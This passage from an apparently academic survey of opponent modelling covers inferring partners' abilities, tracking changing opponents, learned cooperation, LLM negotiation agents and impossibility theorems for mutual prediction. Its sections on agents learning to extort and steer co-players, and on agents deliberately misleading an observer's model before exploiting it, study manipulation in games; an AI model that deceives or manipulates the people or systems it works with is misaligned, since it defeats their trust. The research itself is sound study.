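The results were weaker in Overcooked, which had ten abilities. After five tasks, CE-CM was wrong about 18 to 20% of the abilities. It assigned the partner fewer impossible actions, including on new tasks, but for two of the three types of partner it needed about as many corrections as before. Cooks with the same abilities can divide the work in many equally good ways, so knowing a partner's abilities isn't enough to predict its actions.

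It is also hard to tell inability from preference. A person who never touches the plates may be unable to carry them or may prefer chopping. CE-CM can distinguish the two only because it assumes that the partner follows the best plan its abilities allow, which human players often didn't do. On 225 recorded games by 15 people, CE-CM misjudged 49%, 75% and 46% of the abilities for the three types of partner. A version that compared each game with up to 50 plans per list reduced these error rates to 29%, 39% and 27%.

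This is a clear improvement, but the estimates are still only about as accurate as a very simple guess. Partners of the first type lacked three of the ten abilities, so an observer that assumed they could do everything would have misjudged 30% of them. Separating a partner's lasting abilities from its behaviour in one task is promising, but these results don't yet show that a few games are enough to recover the abilities of real people.

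### Finding out by acting

An observer that takes part in the game can create situations in which the remaining candidates would act differently from one another, rather than wait for informative samples. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the observer gives up to run a test and whether the test's effects are reversible.

Suppose that an observer and its opponent have cooperated throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the opponent always cooperates and a 90% chance that it plays tit-for-tat. The observer can defect once, return to cooperating, and see how the opponent responds. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 and then 0 in these two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so the test costs one point. Against the opponent that always cooperates, it earns 8 instead of 6, and can then gain 2 more in every later round by defecting. With $N$ rounds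 left after the test, the expected gain is

$$0.1\,(2 + 2N) - 0.9 \times 1$$

which is positive if $N$ is at least 4. But if the alternative is an opponent that never forgives, the test also costs 2 points in each remaining round. In a long game, it is then worthwhile only if the observer thinks it at least about as likely as not that the opponent will always cooperate. An observer can therefore make the best possible decision and never learn the truth.

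In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Fudenberg and Levine show that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if players live long and are very patient, because they then experiment enough. But *Learning and Equilibrium* explains why some false beliefs may survive even when players are patient. Suppose each player experiments with probability $1/t$ when given a turn in round $t$. A player who gets a turn in every round will keep experimenting indefinitely, because $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. If a player gets a turn only after someone else's experiment, the chance that such a player experiments in round $t$ is $1/t^2$. Since $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots$ adds up to about 1.64, that player will experiment only about 1.64 times on average, even if the game never ends. An observer may therefore learn how an opponent responds to defection without ever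 learning how it responds to what follows.

When a test is impractical, the observer can at least avoid relying on uncertain predictions. CARE replaces the nominal action only if a cautious estimate of the gain is positive. Li and colleagues set the degree of caution using decisions that the network had not trained on. When they used the average predicted gain instead, the robots replaced the nominal action at 98% of steps and their success rate fell to 42.5%. With the cautious rule, the robots replaced it at 6% of steps and succeeded 85.8% of the time. A somewhat less cautious rule did slightly better, replacing the action at 18% of steps and succeeding 89.2% of the time.

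The guarantee behind this rule applies only to situations like those used to set the rule, which may not include an unfamiliar teammate. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) more conservatively works out every action an agent might take in a changed environment, given the beliefs about the world that fit its past behaviour. This avoids claiming which action is likely, but the set of possible actions may be too large to guide a decision.

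Caution can also preserve false beliefs. An observer that avoids every action with an uncertain result gets no evidence about those actions, just like the player who never defects. It would be better for the observer to test an uncertain action when the test takes few resources and can be reversed, and to hold back otherwise.

To find out how much such remedies can help, researchers could build pairs of agents that act identically in every recorded state but differently elsewhere, including some pairs unlike anything in training. If both members of a pair are equally common, a well-calibrated observer should give them equal probability, so any strong prediction about the unvisited states would be overconfident. The researchers could then let the observer interact with the agents, and measure how many tests it needs to tell the two apart and how much reward it loses. Comparing it with an observer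 that can't run tests and one that already knows the true policy would show how much of the missing information it can recover without too many tests or too much lost reward.

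## Agents that learn, respond or deceive

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour misleads if the agent has changed since. Suppose an agent went left in 50 samples and has gone right in the 50 since. A set encoder that averages the samples gives it the same embedding as an agent that chose at random and went each way 50 times. The observer will predict left with a probability of about one half, although the agent now always goes right. After another 100 moves to the right, the average would still give left a probability of 25%.

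### Forgetting old samples

The simplest fix is a window, which keeps only the latest samples. Decay multiplies the weight of every old sample by a factor $\lambda$ whenever a new one arrives, so a sample $k$ steps old has weight $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, decay gives estimates about as noisy as a window of 19 samples. The table compares both methods with an average over all 100 samples.

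| Method | Moves right before the estimate favours right | Standard error with a coin-flipper | Lag if the agent shifts by 1 point per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 51 | 5 points | about 50 points |
| Last 19 samples | 10 | 11 points | 9 points |
| Decay, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 7 | 11 points | 9 points |

Decay reacts sooner than a window to a sudden change but takes longer to discard old behaviour completely. After 19 moves to the right, a 19-sample window contains only those moves, while decay still gives left a probability of 14%. Both methods give noisier estimates than the whole record when the agent has not changed. They also lose evidence about rare situations. A state that makes up 1% of the samples is missing from a 19-sample window about 83% of the time.

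A third option is to keep every sample and add a time stamp to each. The network $\phi$ can then learn to give old samples less weight in some states but not others. It could also learn patterns that neither a window nor decay can represent. For example, it could predict that an agent that changes direction every 50 moves is about to go left again. But the network learns to use the time stamps only if its training includes agents that change, because the age of a sample doesn't matter when the agent is fixed.

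*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) fits a model of the opponent by behavioural cloning and keeps refitting it to the most recent data. This reduces the model's lag behind an opponent that is still learning but doesn't remove it. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) points out that any model fitted to past experience has this lag, so it simulates the opponent's best response to the observer's current policy and uses the result as a further opponent model.

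### When an average is good enough

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, argue that a model of the opponent's average behaviour can still help an observer adapt to a changing opponent. They start from a variant of fictitious play in which the observer relies on how often the opponent has taken each action, but adds random noise to the expected reward of each of its own actions before picking the best.

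To measure success, let $\mu_t$ be the opponent's policy in round $t$, $\pi_t$ the observer's, and $V$ the observer's expected reward in one round. The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(\pi,\mu_t) - V(\pi_t,\mu_t)\big]$$

Regret measures how much more the observer would have earned with the best single policy, chosen in hindsight. The proposition covers a game with a finite set of actions, simultaneous moves and rewards between 0 and 1. If the noise is Gaussian and its size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, the expected regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, whatever policies the opponent plays. The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

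This doesn't contradict the example of the agent that switched from left to right, because the proposition's standard is modest. Suppose the observer earns 1 for matching the agent's move and 0 otherwise. Always going left earns 50 over the 100 rounds, and so does always going right. An observer that relies on the average matches almost every move in the first half and almost none in the second, so it also earns about 50 and has almost no regret. An observer with a window of 19 earns about 90.

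Regret also does not account for the opponent's reactions, because the formula holds the opponent's policies fixed while varying the observer's. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an observer that always defects against tit-for-tat has no regret, because defecting is the better reply to each of the opponent's moves. Yet steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points a round instead of 1.

Liu and colleagues apply the idea to negotiations between language models. In one game, a seller with a production cost of 43 bargains with a buyer who can pay up to 63. Exact frequencies are useless here because the same message rarely occurs twice. One language model therefore reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part. Another proposes five strategies and drafts a message for each. The system simulates the rest of the negotiation after each message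 and sends the message that gave the best simulated result.

Liu and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the opponent model on these simulations. If the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.05 in total-variation distance at each of five remaining turns, the estimated value of a plan is off by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They give the same kind of bound for the loss from choosing the plan that looks best, but that bound should be twice as large. For example, if the opponent would accept offer A with probability 0.55 and offer B with probability 0.45, a model with errors of just over 0.05 could rank B first, and choosing B would lower the probability of acceptance by 0.10.

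The experiments also tested the method with three further language models, in two games and two roles in each game. In 11 of these 12 combinations, it improved on the plain model by more than any of the alternatives, though some of the differences were tiny. The opponents also had the full history and could change their behaviour. But the experiments don't test whether averaging is harmless, because the model playing the opponent reads the negotiations in order and can detect a recent change. They also don't compare it with a version that is given only recent negotiations. The proposition doesn't cover this system either, since the system uses neither exact frequencies nor added noise.

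### Predicting the next change

An observer can do better than forget old behaviour if the changes follow a pattern. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, assume that the other agent keeps one strategy throughout an interaction and may change it before the next. Their method, LILI, computes an embedding from samples of the last interaction $\tau^{i-1}$ only. These samples contain the observer's own states, actions and rewards. The training task is to predict what happens in the *next* interaction:

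$$z^i = f(\tau^{i-1}), \qquad \max \sum_i\sum_t \log p\big(s^i_{t+1}, r^i_t \mid s^i_t, a^i_t, z^i\big)$$

The embedding thus represents the other agent's next strategy rather than its last one. The observer's policy receives $z^i$ and learns to maximise reward over many interactions. Because the observer's behaviour affects the other agent's next strategy, the observer can learn to steer that agent.

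Xie and colleagues tested LILI with two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always changed its aim to avoid where the observer had last blocked. An observer without an embedding learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91%. Blocks on the left earned a bonus. A version of LILI that maximised reward only within each interaction faced shots in all three directions equally often. The full version got the striker to aim left 41% of the time, close to the maximum of about 50% for a striker that never aims at the same place twice in a row.

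The simpler version also blocked 29 of 40 shots by a human expert, compared with 18 for the observer without an embedding. The full version was too brittle to play against people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when a human shot was slightly off. The human followed the same very simple rule as the striker, so people who change their strategies for other reasons would be a harder test.

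An agent that learns by trial and error changes more gradually, and one interaction may say little about where it is heading. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning*, follow it over its whole training. They assume that the opponent updates its policy once per episode. One recurrent network summarises each episode $k$ in a vector $e_k$, and another tracks how these summaries change:

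$$h_k = f(h_{k-1}, e_k)$$

The model predicts the opponent's next action from $h_{k-1}$ and the events of the current episode. Davies and colleagues train it on recorded learning histories, in which both players start from scratch and learn until their policies settle, so it can learn how such an opponent typically improves.

They tested this in Keep-Away, a game in which a defender tries to keep an attacker from a goal without knowing which of two landmarks it is. Over 15 runs, the model predicted the attacker's actions more accurately and more steadily than a version that didn't track the attacker's learning. A defender that used these predictions did about as well as one trained with direct access to the attacker's policy. However, the attacker used the same learning algorithm in every run. An opponent that learns by a different rule would change its policy in ways the model hadn't seen,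 even if each policy resembled one from training.

### Cooperation through mutual pressure

When both agents adapt, each can try to shape the other's behaviour. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that this can lead selfish agents to cooperate in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

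The learning agents were recurrent networks that received the history of the current game. They played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a simple agent defined by five random probabilities: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners received no label identifying which kind of opponent they faced. Under two learning algorithms, one with an explicit predictive model and one without, the learners learned to cooperate with each other.

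Removing the simple agents from training led to mutual defection instead. Telling the learners who their opponent was, by giving them either the simple agent's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner, had the same effect, so the extra information left both learners worse off.

Weis and colleagues explain this in stages, which they tested separately. An agent that must work out which simple opponent it faces learns to adapt during the game, which makes it exploitable. When they froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share. With one of the algorithms, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round, and the payoffs imply that its victim earned at most 0.5. When two extorters then played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. An agent that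 knows its opponent from the start has no need to adapt during the game, so the other learner has no adaptation to shape.

The result is not always stable. With the algorithm that had no predictive model, pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection. The simple agents remembered only one round, and the experiments covered a single game with two actions.

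### A model of reactions in the observer's own values

Cooperation in those experiments emerged from the mix of opponents, whereas *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) builds it into the observer's action values. A recurrent encoder produces a vector $z$ that describes the other agent, and a second network predicts the other agent's action $\hat b(a)$ for each action $a$ the observer might take. The training loss penalises rapid changes in $z$, so the model treats the other agent's character as fairly stable.

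The observer doesn't know the other agent's rewards, so it estimates them by exchanging the two roles in its own value function:

$$Q^C(s,a,b) = Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\, Q\big(s,\hat b(a),a\big)$$

The second term is the value the observer would get if it had made the other agent's predicted move and the other agent had made the observer's. This requires both agents to have the same actions and the game to work similarly for both, though the exact payoffs may differ.

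In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player 0. In a single round with $\alpha = 1$, if the observer expects cooperation, cooperating scores $3 + 3 = 6$ and defecting scores $4 + 0 = 4$. If it expects defection, cooperating scores $0 + 4 = 4$ and defecting scores $1 + 1 = 2$. The observer cooperates in both cases, so a defector can exploit it. When Morri and colleagues paired this version with an ordinary PPO agent, it earned 0.7 and the PPO agent earned 3.7.

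The full method therefore learns a second policy in which the added term has a minus sign. The same calculation then favours defection in both cases. The observer starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how much worse off the other agent's actions have left it than a cooperative partner's would have. When the total passes a threshold, the observer defects for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again, much like a version of tit-for-tat that is slower to retaliate.

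The table gives the two players' combined reward when one of them is an ordinary PPO agent. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone does badly. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and the one with the lower number takes a bonus from the other.

| Game | Two PPO agents | With a pretrained observer | With an observer still learning | Maximum |
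|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

Morri and colleagues also tested a gridworld in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Two PPO agents together earned 14, a PPO agent and the switching observer earned 16, and a PPO agent and the exploitable, always cooperative version of the observer earned 18. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they suggest that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is dividing the work.

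It is hard to tell how much the latent model contributed, because the main experiments don't compare it with a simpler predictor. In a game with simultaneous moves, the other agent can't react to the observer's current action, so a prediction that depends on this action can only reflect patterns in earlier play. The exchange of roles and the punishment rule might work nearly as well with a simpler predictor.

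### Deceiving the observer

An agent that knows how an observer learns can mislead the observer into forming a false model and then exploit it. Suppose a poker player folds to 50 bluffs in a row, each of which wins the observer 1 chip. The observer concludes that the player is timid and bluffs with 100 chips. The player calls, and the observer has lost 50 chips overall. Until that call, the player's record matched that of a truly timid player, and it contained no large pots. This is the problem of missing situations from the previous section, except that here the player created the gap on purpose.

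An observer that forgets old samples adapts faster, but it can also be easier to deceive. With the whole record from the first example, the agent needed 51 moves to the right to change the observer's prediction, but it needs only ten if the observer keeps only the latest 19 samples.

Agents can learn to manipulate an adaptive opponent without being programmed to, as the extorters did in the experiments by Weis and colleagues. Damer, Gini and Rosenschein (2019), in *The Gift Exchange Game*, study the same problem by searching for the best strategies against a learning opponent in a deliberately simple sequential game. Manipulation can benefit both players, as when an observer steers a defector towards cooperation. LILI's observer, by contrast, steered the striker for its own benefit.

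Any forecasting rule can be defeated by an opponent that knows it. Nachbar (1996), in a working version of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof. Suppose a rule uses the history of a game to calculate the probability that the opponent will go left next. The opponent can go left whenever this probability is at most one half, and right otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5, and an observer that always acts on its forecast loses every round of a game in which it has to match the opponent's move.

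### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An observer that can't rule out deception can still limit its expected losses. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least this value in expectation.

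In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm worked out when this is possible. Their main idea is that the observer can risk what it gains from an opponent's mistakes. If the opponent does something that gives the observer more than the value of the game even when the observer plays its equilibrium strategy, the excess is called a gift. The observer can later risk losing that amount and still do no worse than if it had played safe throughout.

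Consider a matching game in which the observer wins 1 if both players choose the same side and loses 1 if they don't. The opponent may also pass, which gives the observer 0.2. The observer's equilibrium strategy is to choose each side half the time, and the value of the game is 0. Let $k$ be the observer's budget, which starts at 0. If the observer goes left with probability $p \ge 0.5$, the worst case is an opponent that goes right, and the expected loss is $2p - 1$. The observer's strategy is therefore safe as long as

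$$2p - 1 \le k$$

After one pass, $k = 0.2$, so an observer that suspects the opponent of favouring left can go left 60% of the time. If the opponent goes left, the observer's expected gain of 0.2 raises the budget to 0.4, and the observer can go left 70% of the time in the next round. If the opponent goes right, the budget falls to 0 and the observer returns to 50-50. The budget equals the sum of the observer's expected payoffs so far and never falls below zero, so even an opponent that planned the whole sequence can't push the observer's expected total below the value of the game.

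The guarantee concerns expected payoffs, so the observer may still lose through bad luck. It can also keep the observer from exploiting a weak opponent. Without the option to pass, the 50-50 strategy earns 0 against every opponent, so there are no gifts and the budget never grows. A safe observer would then earn nothing from an opponent that always goes left, although the observer could have won every round.

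In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling note that many opponent modellers can do arbitrarily badly against an opponent they can't model. They propose strategies that can fall short of a safe payoff by at most $\varepsilon$. In the game without passes, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the observer can go left 55% of the time and win 0.1 a round on average against the opponent that always goes left. Their algorithm varies $\varepsilon$ during play.

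In large games such as no-limit Texas hold'em, nobody can compute the exact equilibrium in practice. Jeary and Turrini therefore propose a different definition of the value the player must secure, and *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) introduces another standard, "adaptation safety". Mixing equilibrium play with a best response, as StratFormer does in training, gives no such guarantee. Safety is also a poor goal in games that aren't zero-sum. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the most a player can guarantee itself is 1 point a round, by always defecting, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

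### Why two learners may never predict each other

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that two rational players may never learn to predict each other, however long they observe each other, because each player's best response may be a strategy that the other had ruled out.

His example is matching pennies, in which one player, the matcher, wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player believes that the opponent either tosses the coin every time, always shows heads or always shows tails, and gives each possibility some probability. The matcher's best plan is then to copy the opponent's first move forever, and the other player's is to do the opposite of the matcher's first move forever. Suppose the matcher starts with heads and the other player with tails. From the second round on, both show tails, and the matcher wins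 every time. The losing player has seen heads once and then only tails, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so the player is certain that the matcher is tossing a coin. Every move is equally good against a coin-tosser, so the losing player has no reason to change.

Adding more strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar considers infinitely repeated two-player games in which later payoffs count for less and neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any alternative whatever the opponent does. He asks for a set of plausible strategies with two properties:

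- Whenever both players use strategies from the set, each learns to predict the other.
- Each player has a best response that belongs to the set.

The theorem is that no set has both properties if the players are sufficiently impatient and the set is "neutral". For some games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, it holds however patient the players are. A set is neutral, roughly, if it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the players and their actions alike, includes trivial variants of its members, doesn't shrink when more actions become available, and includes some strategies that don't randomise. These conditions are meant to exclude beliefs that already fit together. If each player were certain from the start that the other was tossing a coin, tossing a coin would be a best response for both, but that assumes the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain.

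Something similar could happen to two observers trained only on fixed opponents. Each would learn to adapt, which would make it unlike any opponent the other had trained on.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends the result to more general conditions. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that players need to be able to learn only the strategies in the set that are optimal to play, not all of them. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

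Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs. They start from a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action some probability, as in matching pennies. They then change each payoff by a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, discount the future and learn only from observed actions. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error in its forecast probabilities goes to zero. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, and that play never settles near an equilibrium.

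The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If a player is sure to choose heads, an opponent who predicts well will foresee this and respond in a way that makes heads a mistake. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose matching on heads is worth 1 to a player, matching on tails is worth 1.03, and not matching is worth 0. The player is indifferent only if it expects heads with a probability of exactly $1.03/2.03 \approx 0.507$. Its forecast depends on the history of play, and there are only finitely many histories of a given length, so the chance that one of these forecasts exactly fits a randomly drawn payoff is zero. Most of the proof extends this reasoning to players who plan ahead.

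The theorem relies heavily on perfect rationality, so its argument doesn't apply to a neural-network policy, which usually gives several actions some probability even when their values differ slightly. The players' long-run action frequencies may also look like an equilibrium to an outsider even though neither player predicts the other's next move, as in matching pennies under fictitious play.

The proofs also concern players who are each trying to predict and outplay the other. Foster and Young cite an earlier theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showing that rational players do learn to predict each other if each gives the other's actual strategy some probability from the start. This condition is easier to meet when only one side is modelling the other. A tagger can learn the habits of a runner that ignores it if its training has prepared it for such runners.
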